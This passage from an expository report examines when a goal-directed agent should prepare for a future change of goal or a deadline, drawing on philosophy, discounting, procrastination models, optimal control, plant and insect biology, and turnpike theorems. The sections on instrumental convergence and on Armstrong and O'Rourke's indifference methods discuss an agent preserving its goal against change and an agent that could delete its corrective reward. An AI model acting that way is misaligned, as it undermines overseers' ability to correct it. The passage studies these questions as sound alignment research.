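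In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit developed the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the aims he has when he acts. He used it against the view that a person should care equally about all parts of his own life but need not care about anyone else's. Parfit asked why, if a reason can depend on whose life is at stake, it can't also depend on the time. He also described a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, the socialist signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He foresees his later wishes and prepares against them, as the cup-maker would by buying a lock.

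Learning Italian is an easier case because, apart from taking up a few free evenings, it doesn't conflict with anything the traveller wants now. The Russian's present aims are opposed to his later ones, and it is hard to believe that reason requires him to help the landlord he may become. Nagel's principle is more persuasive when a person's circumstances change than when their ideals do.

Richard Pettigrew proposes something in between in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. In the factory example, give the paperclip-maker a weight of w and the cup-maker 1 − w. Building by day 80 instead of waiting until day 100 gains 1,000 paperclips and loses 100 cups, so the agent builds if

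1,000w > 100(1 − w)

which means w must be more than 1/11, or about 9%. Present-goal evaluation sets w at zero, and equal concern for both selves sets it at one half. The calculation needs a rate at which to compare one self's paperclips with another self's cups. The table's rate of one to one belonged to a single agent that valued both. Here neither self does, so the rate is an additional assumption, and much of the difficulty in Pettigrew's approach lies in justifying one.

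### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Keeping one's final goal unchanged is usually counted as one of these. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that it shouldn't be.

Their argument concerns means-rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Suppose that on day 99 the cup-maker could press a button to keep its goal, and doesn't. Through day 99 it wants cups and makes 10 a day. From day 100 it makes none, but it no longer wants any. It never has a goal and fails to do what that goal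 requires at the time. One could still call the change irrational if some goals were better than others in themselves, but the authors set that standard aside because people who argue for instrumental convergence usually also accept orthogonality.

A common reading of means-rationality gives the argument some support. On this "wide-scope" reading, a person violates means-rationality only by having an end, believing that a certain means is necessary and not intending that means, all at the same time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains, the person can avoid this by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. The supplement also reports the objection that these options don't seem equally rational.

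Critics on LessWrong replied that the argument works only for an agent that values the present moment, like the today-only agent in the previous section. The cup-maker adds up cups over all future days, so on day 99 it still wants the 1,000 more cups it knows the button would bring. By not pressing it, the cup-maker fails that day to take a necessary means. The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that an agent normally mustn't deprive itself of means it will need later, but makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, since nobody can fail to achieve a goal that is no longer theirs. The critics answered that an agent is means-irrational when it doesn't take the means, even if no failure follows.

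For utility maximisers of the kind this report describes, the critics seem right. The score on day 99 includes cups made later, so giving up the goal lowers it. The paper's claim is more plausible for goals in the looser, everyday sense. Someone who intends to finish a crossword, for example, needn't take precautions against losing interest in it. Rhyss (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, describes the claim as one about what rationality requires, not as a prediction that agents will abandon their goals. This dispute hardly affects the timing of preparation, because the cup-maker builds no paperclip factory before day 100 whether or not reason requires it to press the button.

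### Compensating an agent for the change

Someone who wants to replace an agent's goal may want the agent to work fully toward the old goal until the change and toward the new one afterward, without resisting the change or preparing for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show how an extra reward at the moment of the change can produce this behavior.

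Their running example is a robot at a concert. It gives wristbands to adults at the door and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it simply maximises both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, including children, to prepare for more drink sales later. A 1% chance of an identity check and a penalty isn't enough to stop it. Giving everyone a wristband has an expected reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to guests who look old enough.

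The remedy is a corrective reward that the agent receives just after the change:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

R is the old reward function, R′ the new one, h the history up to that point and π the agent's policy. V*(R, h) is the most total reward the agent could have expected from R if it had kept pursuing it, and V(R′, π, h) is the total it expects from R′. The agent maximises R′ + C. Before the change, V(R′, π, h) is added as expected new reward and subtracted in C. These terms cancel, leaving V*(R, h), so the agent acts as if only the old reward mattered. After the change, C is fixed, so the agent pursues R′.

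In the factory example, R counts cups, R′ counts paperclips and the change comes on day 100.

| | Waits until day 100 | Builds on days 80 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cups made before day 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Cups it could have made afterwards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Paperclips it will make | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Corrective reward C | 2,000 − 4,000 = −2,000 | 1,900 − 5,000 = −3,100 |
| Paperclips plus C | 2,000 | 1,900 |

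Building early gains 1,000 paperclips, but C subtracts exactly 1,000, leaving only the loss of 100 cups, so the agent waits. From day 100, each further paperclip raises its total by one, so it starts building immediately. The deduction has to depend on what the agent has actually done. If the designers always deducted 4,000, an agent that built early would score 5,000 + 1,900 − 4,000 = 2,900, which is more than it would score by waiting.

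Compensation also removes the agent's motive to lock in its goal. A cup-maker ends with 2,000 points whether it keeps its goal or accepts the change, so it wouldn't give up a single cup to prevent the change. In an earlier paper, Armstrong proves a similar result for a change triggered by a signal, and notes that, as a side effect, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. For example, on day 99 it would destroy a finished paperclip factory to gain one cup.

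V*(R, h) also has a less obvious side effect, because it counts cups the agent will never make. Suppose that from day 90 the cup-maker could give up ten days' output, 100 cups, to build a machine that adds 20 cups a day from day 110. The compensated agent builds it, because the machine raises V*(R, h) from 2,000 to 3,700. Then its goal changes and the machine stands idle. An ordinary cup-maker that couldn't prevent the change would make the 100 cups instead. The compensated agent knows its goal will change on day 100, but it plans like the ignorant agent described above, as if its goal will stay the same.

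Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, (1 − ε)V(R′, π, h), for some small ε. Before the change, the agent then maximises V*(R, h) + εV(R′, π, h), which gives it a small interest in paperclips. In the factory example, building early changes this total by 1,000ε − 100, so the agent still waits if ε is below 10%. If building doesn't reduce the number of cups, any positive ε gives the agent a reason to have the factory ready by day 100.

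## Working back from the deadline: lead time, cost and discount rate

Under the production goal, an agent that doesn't discount can start building on any day up to day 80 and end with the same total. If an agent with the same goal discounts at a rate of r per day, anything it makes t days from now has a weight of e^(−rt).

Even a very small r breaks the tie. An agent that starts on day 41 instead of day 40 makes 5 more cups on day 40 and 5 fewer on day 60, because building ends a day later. The factory is still ready long before day 100, so the agent loses no paperclips. With r above zero, 5 cups on day 40 are worth more than 5 cups on day 60, so the agent gains by waiting. The same is true on every day before day 80, so an agent that discounts at all won't start before then.

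### When waiting beats preparing

From day 80, each day of delay saves 5 cups but loses 50 paperclips. The agent gets the cups on the day itself and would have made the paperclips 20 days later, so it delays if

5 > 50e^(−20r)

Solving for r gives the threshold

r* = ln(50/5)/20 ≈ 0.115 per day

which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.89. With a lower rate the agent starts on day 80, and with a higher one it waits until day 100.

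| Discount factor γ | Rate r per day | Cups saved by a day's delay | Present value of the 50 lost paperclips | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 50 | any day up to 80 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 5 | 40.9 | day 80 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 5 | 17.9 | day 80 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5 | 6.1 | day 80 |
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 5 | 1.9 | day 100 |

No discount rate makes day 90 the single best day to start. On every day from 80 to 99, the agent can make the same trade, giving up 5 cups now to get 50 paperclips 20 days later, so an agent that prefers to keep the cups on day 80 also prefers to keep them on each day through day 99. On day 100, waiting no longer saves any cups, so even the most impatient agent starts building.

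The impatient agent (γ = 0.85) keeps 100 cups by waiting, but loses 1,000 paperclips. On day 80, it values those cups at about 32 and the paperclips at about 12, so waiting is the correct choice by its own weights. The same trade would look terrible to anyone who doesn't discount.

The agent builds on day 100 only because cups stop counting then. If cups kept counting alongside the paperclips, the threshold would change only slightly, to ln(11)/20, or about 0.120, but an agent above it would never build the factory, because on every day it would value the cups more.

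### Why the distance to the deadline drops out

Write c for the cost of a day's preparation, b for the value of a day's output once the preparation is finished, and L for the lead time. If a day's delay saves c now and loses b after L days, the threshold is

r* = ln(b/c)/L

Exponential discounting keeps the ratio between the weights of day 80 and day 100 the same on whatever day the agent plans. When the agent compares a cost on day 80 with a benefit on day 100, the 20 days between them therefore affect the result, but the number of days from now to the deadline doesn't.

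An agent can care very little about a distant objective and still prepare for it on time. With r = 0.1, an agent on day 0 values all 5,000 paperclips together at about 0.024 of a cup, so cancelling the second hundred days would hardly matter to it. It still plans to build on day 80, because the cost of building then, discounted to day 0, is even smaller, at about 0.015 of a cup.

The distance to the deadline matters when an agent cannot postpone its preparations. Suppose a builder will put up the factory on days 0 to 19 or not at all. With r = 0.1, the cups the agent would give up are worth about 45 on day 0 and the paperclips about 0.024, so it refuses. If the builder made the same offer on day 80, the cups would again be worth about 45, but the paperclips would be worth about 71, and the agent would accept.

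Whether steeper discounting makes an agent act sooner or later also depends on whether the action brings a reward or a cost first. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on while it waits. With γ = 0.95, the agent does best by waiting three steps and taking 4/5. With γ = 0.8, it does best by waiting one step and taking 2/3. Steeper discounting makes this agent act sooner because acting brings a reward, but it makes an agent prepare later because preparation brings a cost first.

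### Later costs and shorter lead times

The discount rate affects preparation in two ways. Any positive rate gives the agent a reason to move the cost of preparing closer to the deadline, which loses no paperclips. A higher rate also makes some preparations not worth their cost, depending on their lead time. The table varies the factory's build time but keeps its cost and daily output the same.

| Lead time | Latest start that has the factory ready on day 100 | Highest rate at which the agent starts then | Discount factor at that rate |
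|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | day 95 | 0.461 | 0.63 |
| 20 days | day 80 | 0.115 | 0.89 |
| 50 days | day 50 | 0.046 | 0.955 |
| 100 days | day 0 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

If a factory takes 20 days to build, an agent with γ = 0.95 starts early enough to have it ready on day 100. If it takes 50 days, the agent waits until day 100 to start, when building no longer means giving up cups that count toward its goal. It then has only 50 days to run the finished factory. The agent has the same terminal goal in both cases and values the paperclips equally.

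This makes a lack of preparation hard to interpret. On day 50 of the basic example, an agent with γ = 0.99 and an agent with γ = 0.85 both make 10 cups a day, and neither has laid a brick. An observer can't tell them apart until day 80, when the patient one starts building.

Lead time also matters more than the size of the prize, because the formula contains the lead time itself but only the logarithm of b/c. Halving the lead time to 10 days doubles the threshold to 0.23. To match that through higher output, the factory would have to make 500 paperclips a day instead of 50. Building faster can help even if the agent gives up more each day. If it could build in 10 days by giving up 10 cups a day, it would still give up 100 cups in total, but the threshold would rise to ln(5)/10, or about 0.161. Some agents that would have waited until day 100 would then start on day 90.

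A rate of 0.115 a day is far higher than people normally use for money. The economist Carolyn Fischer notes in *Read This Paper Later* (1999) that even 1% a day comes to nearly 3,800% a year. But only the product of the rate and the lead time matters. If each step in the example were a year, the factory would take 20 years to build and the threshold would be about 11.5% a year, a much more ordinary rate. With the original daily costs and outputs, an agent that discounted at 300% a year would accept a lead time of up to about 600 days.

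### When each unit of work costs the same

So far the agent has chosen only when to begin, and the work has then gone on at a fixed pace. In many kinds of preparation, the agent can also choose the pace. A student with a term paper can write a page a day for a month or write the whole paper in the final weekend.

Fischer's paper models a student who must put in R hours of work within T days and would rather spend the time on leisure, which she discounts exponentially. Fischer treats her leisure as an exhaustible resource, like the ore in a mine. She has 24T hours before the deadline, must work for R of them, and decides how quickly to use up the rest.

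If every hour of leisure is worth the same to her, however many she has had that day, the solution is extreme. Without discounting, all schedules that finish on time are equally good. With any positive discount rate, she does nothing at first and then works around the clock for the last R/24 days. A paper that needs 72 hours, due in 10 days, means seven days of leisure followed by three days without sleep. (Fischer invites readers "of less hardy stock" to choose a daily maximum below 24 hours.)

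The factory is an example. It needs 20 days of building, each costing 5 cups, and the agent can do at most one day's worth per day. Below the threshold, the agent does all the building in the last 20 days before the deadline.

Project managers calculate the same dates with the critical path method. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, presented it as a way for technical management to coordinate the many activities in a large project. The method gives the shortest time a project can take and the possible start and finish times of each activity (eCampusOntario, *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures*). A planner works forwards from the start to find the earliest times and backwards from the deadline to find the latest.

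Suppose the factory's 20 days cover four tasks. The foundations take 5 days and the walls, which need foundations, take 7. The machines take 9 days to arrive after the agent orders them. Installing them takes 8 days and requires both the walls and the machines.

| Task | Duration | Earliest start | Latest start for a factory ready on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 5 days | day 0 | day 80 |
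| Walls | 7 days | day 5 | day 85 |
| Delivery of machines | 9 days | day 0 | day 83 |
| Installation | 8 days | day 12 | day 92 |

The foundations, walls and installation form the critical path, and their durations add up to the project's lead time of 20 days. Shortening the delivery wouldn't bring the opening forward, because the machines still couldn't be installed until the walls were finished.

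The goal and the discount rate determine where in each interval the agent should start. With the stock goal, which counts the paperclips in existence on day 100, the agent wants the factory as soon as possible, so it starts the foundations on day 0. Only the delivery can wait, until day 3. With the production goal and no discounting, the agent can start each task at any point in its interval, as long as the tasks follow in order. If the agent discounts and each task has a cost, it should begin each one at its latest start, so it orders the machines on day 83 even though work on the site began on day 80. A late delivery would then delay the opening. A later section covers what an agent should do when build times are uncertain.

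Discounting can also affect the order of tasks. Fischer shows that if two tasks have the same deadline and neither depends on the other, a student who discounts should finish the less unpleasant one first. If an early hour of hard work switches places with a later hour of easy work, the total work stays the same but the worse hour comes later. Psychologists had observed that procrastinators do easy tasks first, which is sensible in her model.

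### When working harder gets more expensive

The last-minute schedule depends on each unit of work costing the same, but for most people the tenth hour of work in a day is harder than the first. A simple model sets the cost of doing w units of work in a day at w²/2, so doubling the day's work quadruples its cost. A little more work then costs about w per unit, where w is the amount already done that day.

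Say that the agent must do W units of work by day T. If it moves a small unit from day s to day t, it saves e^(−rs)w(s) and pays e^(−rt)w(t). In the best schedule, no such move can be an improvement, so e^(−rt)w(t) must be the same on every day. It follows that

w(t) = w(0)e^(rt)

and daily effort grows at exactly the discount rate. If time is continuous, requiring the total to equal W gives

w(t) = W × r e^(rt)/(e^(rT) − 1)

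For r = 0, this becomes W/T every day, so the agent spreads the work evenly. For positive r, half of the work is still to come at time

h = ln[(e^(rT) + 1)/2]/r

With 100 days and r = 0.05, h is about 86.3, so half the work falls in roughly the last 14 days. The table shows how 100 units of work divide over 100 days at different values of r.

| Rate r per day | Daily work at the start | Daily work at the end | Work done by day 50 | Final days containing half the work |
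|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 5.03 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.115 | 0.0001 | 11.5 | 0.3 | 6 |

Every agent in the table starts on day 0, including the one that does almost nothing for weeks, because the first small amount of work in a day has almost no cost, so doing some work early is always worthwhile. It is therefore more useful to ask when an agent does most of its work than when it starts.

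The agent again has a clear start date if even the first unit of work has a cost. If we add a fixed cost of 1 to every unit in the example with r = 0.05, the agent does nothing until about day 58, then builds up to about 7 units a day by the end. Fischer gets the same result for students who dislike the task itself. A constant dislike makes their workload rise more steeply. Without discounting, the dislike would make no difference, because they have to do the same number of hours anyway.

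Discounting can make a job not worth doing, even when the agent chooses its own schedule. In the example without the fixed cost, an agent with r = 0 takes the job if the reward on day 100 is worth more than 50. With r = 0.05, the reward must be worth more than about 252. The threshold rises because cramming adds to the total cost, so the agent has to do some of the work well before the reward arrives, and the discounted reward has to outweigh the cost of that early work. If the agent could do all the work on the last day at no extra cost, the discount rate would hardly matter.

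Someone who wants the work done more evenly can set an intermediate deadline. With r = 0.05 and no such deadline, an agent has done only 8 of its 100 units by day 50. If it must hand in 50 by then, its effort rises towards day 50, drops, and rises again towards day 100, as Fischer found for a student with a midterm. The total undiscounted cost of the work falls from about 127 to about 74, compared with 50 for a perfectly even schedule. But the extra deadline makes the agent worse off by its own discounted measure, because it could have followed that schedule anyway and chose not to.

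Storage costs can make an agent work late even if it doesn't discount the future. The lecture notes *Analysis and Optimization* (2016) describe a firm that has to produce a fixed number of units by a fixed date at the lowest total cost, including storage. If storage costs the same per unit per day, and the cost of production rises with the square of the daily rate, the cheapest plan starts slowly and speeds up even with r = 0. The production rate rises linearly in this case, whereas discounting alone makes it rise exponentially.

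### How well does this describe people?

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced discounted utility in its modern form in 1937, in a five-page article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's main purpose was to measure how much satisfaction people get from different levels of income, not to predict when they will do things, and that discounting was a step in the method.

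Samuelson imagined a person who receives a sum of money and decides how to spend it over a period. The person maximises

J = ∫ U(x)e^(−πt) dt, with t running from 0 to b

where x is the rate of spending, U(x) is the satisfaction it brings at that moment, π is the discount rate and b is the end of the period. Unspent money earns interest, which the next section takes up. In the best plan, the extra satisfaction from spending a little more at time t grows at the discount rate minus the interest rate. Without interest, it grows at the discount rate, just as the cost of a little more work does in the quadratic example. Samuelson's spender has less and less to live on as the period goes by, while the worker has more and more to do.

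Samuelson also wrote that somebody who discounts from the present moment makes the same decision at each instant as somebody who settled the whole plan at the beginning, and so has no reason to revise the plan along the way. This holds for a constant discount rate. A later section covers agents whose rates change with the delay.

He nevertheless called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises an integral of this form, and he denied that utility in his sense had any connection with welfare. Economists still quickly adopted the formula to describe behaviour and to judge public policies. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no empirical research had shown that it was correct.

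Economists before Samuelson gave several reasons why people put the present first. In 1834, John Rae mentioned the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure close at hand, among others. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought that people fail to imagine their future wants. Samuelson's formula combines all of these reasons in a single discount rate. Frederick and colleagues think this was a mistake, because the motives don't apply equally to every choice. They report that attempts to measure people's discount rates have produced "spectacular variation" and no agreed average.

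None of this affects the calculations for the factory agent, which discounts exponentially by definition, but it matters to anyone using a discount rate to explain why a person started late. The formula also assumes that satisfaction in one period doesn't depend on what happened in the others. Applied to work, that leaves out fatigue from the day before and the momentum some writers get from a good morning.

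Fischer asked how much ordinary procrastination a model of a rational, time-consistent student could explain. One study she cites estimated that 95% of college students procrastinate, and in another, 46% said they nearly always or always did so when writing a term paper. The most common reason, given by about 61%, was having too many other things to do. Her model fits this reasonably well, because in it a student with several deadlines works on the nearest and leaves the rest.

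The amount of delay is much harder to explain. Under a common assumption about how willing people are to shift leisure between days, even a 1% daily fall in the student's leisure would require the discount rate of nearly 3,800% a year mentioned above. The higher estimates from people's actual behaviour, such as their purchases of household appliances, are around 300%. In the quadratic example, someone with that rate would do half of a 100-day job in the last 45 days, close to the 50 days it would take at a steady pace.

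Fischer suggests several additions to her model that would produce more delay without such extreme discount rates, including competing tasks, a dislike of the work and the effort of getting started. She accepts that her model can't explain procrastination that the students themselves regret, because a time-consistent student who stays up all night before the deadline is doing what she planned from the beginning.

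## Resources that grow: general preparation early, specific preparation late

The resources in the factory example don't grow, so the agent gains nothing by saving early. Many real resources do grow. Money earns interest, a plant's leaves feed the growth of more leaves, and a machine shop can make more machine tools. An agent with resources like these may have good reason to start preparing on the first day, even if it discounts the future.

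We can see why by replacing the paperclip factory with a workshop whose machines can do two jobs. They can copy themselves, which makes the workshop's capacity K grow at a rate of g per day, or make paperclips, which gives the agent a reward of K per day. The agent can divide the machines between the two jobs in any proportion. Paperclips count until a final date T, and leftover machines are worth nothing.

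Suppose K starts at 1, g is 0.1 per day, T is day 100 and the agent doesn't discount. The table shows how many paperclips it makes if it copies machines until a certain day and then makes only paperclips.

| Day on which it stops copying | Capacity on that day | Total paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 148 | 7,400 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 59,600 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 81,000 |
| 95 | 13,360 | 66,800 |
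| 100 | 22,026 | 0 |

The best day to switch to making paperclips is day 90. The agent therefore makes none for the first 90% of the time, even though paperclips are its only goal and any made earlier would also count.

### When to stop investing

Pontryagin's maximum principle, named after the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, gives the switching date for any growth rate and discount rate. The idea is to put a price on capacity. The price on day t, written m(t), is how much the agent's total from that day on would rise if it had one more unit of capacity. At each moment, the agent should then maximise its immediate reward plus the value, at that price, of the capacity it adds:

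H = (1 − u)K + m × ugK

where u is the share of capacity it invests. A unit of capacity earns 1 if the agent uses it and gm if the agent invests it. The agent should therefore invest everything while gm is above 1 and use everything once gm is below 1. Splitting the machines between the two jobs is never better than putting them all on the more valuable one.

To find the price, work backwards from T, when extra capacity is worth nothing. Just before T, the agent is using all its capacity, so an extra unit earns 1 per day until the end. With discounting, its value is

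m(t) = (1 − e^(−r(T−t)))/r

The further t is from the end, the higher this price. At the point where it reaches 1/g, investing and using are equally good. Before then, investing is better, and it stays better all the way back to day 0, so the agent switches only once. Setting m equal to 1/g gives the length of the final period of use:

τ = −ln(1 − r/g)/r

and the switch comes on day T − τ. As r tends to zero, τ tends to 1/g, which is 10 days in the example. On day 90, a unit that spends a day copying gives up one paperclip and adds a tenth of a machine. That tenth of a machine makes one paperclip in the ten days that remain, so the agent just breaks even.

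| Discount rate r per day | Final period of use, τ | Switch | Capacity at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | day 90 | 8,100 |
| 0.05 | 13.9 days | about day 86 | 5,500 |
| 0.09 | 25.6 days | about day 74 | 1,700 |
| 0.099 | 46.5 days | about day 53 | 210 |
| 0.1 or more | the whole time | never invests | 1 |

If r is at least g, the agent never invests, however distant T is. Even a machine that worked forever would produce discounted output worth only 1/r, which is no more than 1/g.

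With the factory, discounting delayed the start of building. Here, a higher discount rate makes the agent stop investing sooner, but an agent whose rate is low enough to invest at all still starts on day 0. An observer could therefore tell an agent with r = 0.09 from one with r = 0.11 on the first day, because only the more patient one would be copying machines.

When the agent stops investing also depends on what the utility function counts. If only the capacity in existence at T counts, making paperclips adds no utility, so the agent invests throughout and ends with a capacity of 22,026. Under the production goal, which runs to day 200, an undiscounted agent switches to making paperclips on day 190, so it makes none for most of the period in which they count. If the same machines could make cups that count before day 100, it wouldn't make any of those either, because growth is worth more.

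No real workshop could grow by 10% a day for six months, but the comparison on each day depends only on the growth still available. Biologists have applied the same comparison to organisms whose growth rate changes with the weather.

### Annual plants

An annual plant can put the products of photosynthesis into leaves and roots, which let it grow faster, or into seeds, which don't. Although the plant doesn't plan, *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* justifies using an optimisation model because the plants that reproduce most successfully win out over many generations, so their descendants should have a schedule for growth and seed production close to the best one.

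Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited*, worked out this schedule for a growing season of known length. The plant should grow only leaves, stems and roots at first, then switch completely to seeds. If R is the daily production per unit of leaf weight, L the share of the growing body that consists of leaves, and q the fraction of leaf weight that the plant can reuse for seeds at the end, the switch should come at

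T − 1/(RL) + q/R

Since RL is the plant's growth rate, this is the undiscounted formula with an extra term for salvage. With R = 0.2 and L = 0.5, a plant that can't reuse its leaves should switch 10 days before the end. If it can reuse 40% of their weight, it should switch later, 8 days before the end, because its leaves are still worth something on the last day.

Growth also varies with the season. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019) models a plant whose relative growth rate changes from day to day. The plant should flower when the growth rates for the remaining days add up to 1. At a steady 10% a day, this happens 10 days before the end of the season. If growth slows to 5% a day in autumn, it happens 20 days before the end.

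This rule requires information about the rest of the season, which a plant can't have. Since at least the 18th century, people have instead predicted flowering by adding up the warmth since spring and expecting flowers when the sum reaches a certain level. Johansson and Bolmgren show that the two rules give the same flowering date if the season's total is the same every year, however the warmth is distributed. Suppose the daily growth rates normally add up to 5 over the season. A plant that flowers when the sum reaches 4 leaves 1 for making seeds. In a warm year with a total of 6, the best time to flower is when the sum reaches 5, but the plant still flowers at 4, so it flowers earlier than usual when it should flower later. Any agent that times its preparations by how much it has already done, rather than by how much time is left, risks the same mistake.

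Experiments on cocklebur, a weed that flowers when the days grow short, give the model some support. Hirose (2008), in *Physiological constraints on reproductive allocation in monocarpic species*, reports that using artificial day lengths to make the plants flower earlier or later than normal reduced their reproductive yield. This is evidence that the natural date is a good one, but it doesn't confirm the formula. Extra carbon dioxide made the plants larger without increasing their yield, because cocklebur seeds contain a lot of nitrogen and nitrogen was in short supply. A model with a single kind of capacity can't reproduce that result.

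### Insect colonies

Bumblebees, some other bees and many wasps have colonies that last a single season. A queen founds the colony in spring and raises workers, which gather food for more workers. Later, the colony raises new queens and males, which biologists call sexuals. The workers die at the end of the season, so the number of sexuals the colony has raised by then determines its reproductive success.

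Macevicz and Oster published the standard model of such colonies in 1976. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, restate it in daily steps. Each worker provides food for c eggs a day and survives to the next day with probability q. If W is the number of workers, S the number of sexuals and u the share of food that goes to sexuals, then

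W(next day) = qW + (1 − u)cW

S(next day) = S + ucW

Again, the best plan is to raise only workers and then switch completely to sexuals. Control theorists call this a "bang-bang" strategy.

Worker deaths have the same effect here as discounting did in the workshop, because a worker that may die next week is less valuable today. Mitesser and colleagues estimate that c is 0.15 and q is 0.95 for *Lasioglossum malachurum*, a bee they studied near Würzburg in Germany. A survival rate of 95% a day corresponds to a death rate of about 0.051. With g = 0.15 and r = 0.051, the workshop formula puts the switch about 8 days before the end of the bees' season, which has about 50 days of foraging.

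Some colonies do switch suddenly. The thesis *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects* uses the same kind of model to explain abrupt changes in two wasps, *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*. Its model puts the switch about one generation before the end of the season. According to *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee*, a study of bumblebees, the factors that trigger the change remain mostly unknown.

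### Why many switches are gradual

Many other species fit the model less well. Mitesser and colleagues cite reports of wasps, bumblebees and other bees that shift gradually from raising workers to raising sexuals. In five colonies of *L. malachurum*, they found that the two overlapped for about 11 days.

A common explanation is that the colonies are hedging against an early end to the season. Cohen found that if the length of the season is random, the best transition for a plant is gradual, and becomes more so as the variance increases. Oster and Wilson made a similar claim about insects in 1978. The argument sounds plausible because a colony that had raised only workers when the cold arrived would leave no descendants.

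Mitesser and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about season length could explain the 11-day overlap. From German temperature and plant records, they estimated that the bees' season varies by a standard deviation of about 5 days. They then calculated the best strategy over many years, using the geometric mean of success, which falls to zero if a colony fails completely in any year. When season lengths were spread evenly over a range, the best strategy was still an abrupt switch, but an earlier one. When they were normally distributed, the best strategy had an overlap of less than 5 days. An abrupt switch already offers protection, because a colony that has begun its final phase has produced some sexuals even if the season ends early. Uncertainty about the season therefore seems to explain less than half of the overlap in these bees.

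Diminishing returns are a more promising explanation. The abrupt switch depends on every extra worker adding as much as the last one did. In real colonies, output per worker often falls as the colony grows. A queen can also lay only so many eggs a day, so extra workers add little once the colony can supply all of them. In the thesis on insect colonies, diminishing returns mean that the best plan can include producing workers and sexuals at the same time. A later analysis, *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*, likewise links gradual switches to productivity that doesn't rise in proportion to colony size. It also finds that conflict between queens and workers over the sexes of the offspring changes the date of the switch but doesn't make it gradual. Mitesser and colleagues mention a different conflict that might make it gradual, in which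 some workers may serve their own interests by leaving to hibernate and found colonies the next year.

The same reasoning applies to money. Samuelson's spender, from the previous section, earns interest on whatever he hasn't spent. If each extra pound gave him as much satisfaction as the last, and the interest rate was higher than his discount rate, he would save everything until the end. But extra spending on a single day brings less and less satisfaction, so he spends some money throughout instead of going through a long period of pure saving. If his satisfaction is the logarithm of his spending, the best plan is to increase spending at a rate equal to the interest rate minus his discount rate. With interest of 5% a year and a discount rate of 2%, he spends 3% more each year.

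### The turnpike

The workshop has only one kind of capacity. An agent with several kinds also has to choose the mix. Turnpike theorems show that, over a long horizon, the right mix at the start mostly doesn't depend on the goal.

A hypothetical workshop starts with one lathe and one furnace. It takes one of each to make anything, and each pair produces a fifth of a new machine of either kind per day; partial machines count too. One agent wants as many lathes as possible on day 100, and another wants as many furnaces as possible.

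An agent that makes only lathes from day 0 has one working pair throughout the 100 days and ends with 21 lathes. It does much better if it keeps the numbers of lathes and furnaces equal, because each then grows by 10% a day. An extra furnace lets the workshop make another fifth of a lathe a day, so it is worth more than an extra lathe if more than five days remain. The agent that wants lathes should therefore keep the numbers equal until day 95, when it has about 13,360 of each, and then make only lathes, which leaves it with about 26,700. The agent that wants furnaces should behave identically until day 95 and then make only furnaces.

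The economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named the effect in a 1958 book, after the American word for a toll highway. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) quotes their comparison: "It is exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". A traveller on a long journey should detour to reach the highway, whatever the destination, but the best route for a short journey may never touch it. Likewise, an agent with five days or less to accumulate lathes should make only lathes from the beginning. The starting stock matters only briefly. If the workshop began with one lathe and three furnaces, the agent should make only lathes for about five and a half days to balance the numbers, then join the same path.

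Samuelson had implicitly conjectured such results in 1949, according to *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020), and Lionel McKenzie proved theorems for a broader class of economic models in the 1960s. Modern versions cover many control problems outside economics. In a typical one, the best path stays close to a steady state, and its distance from that state on day t is at most

C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)))

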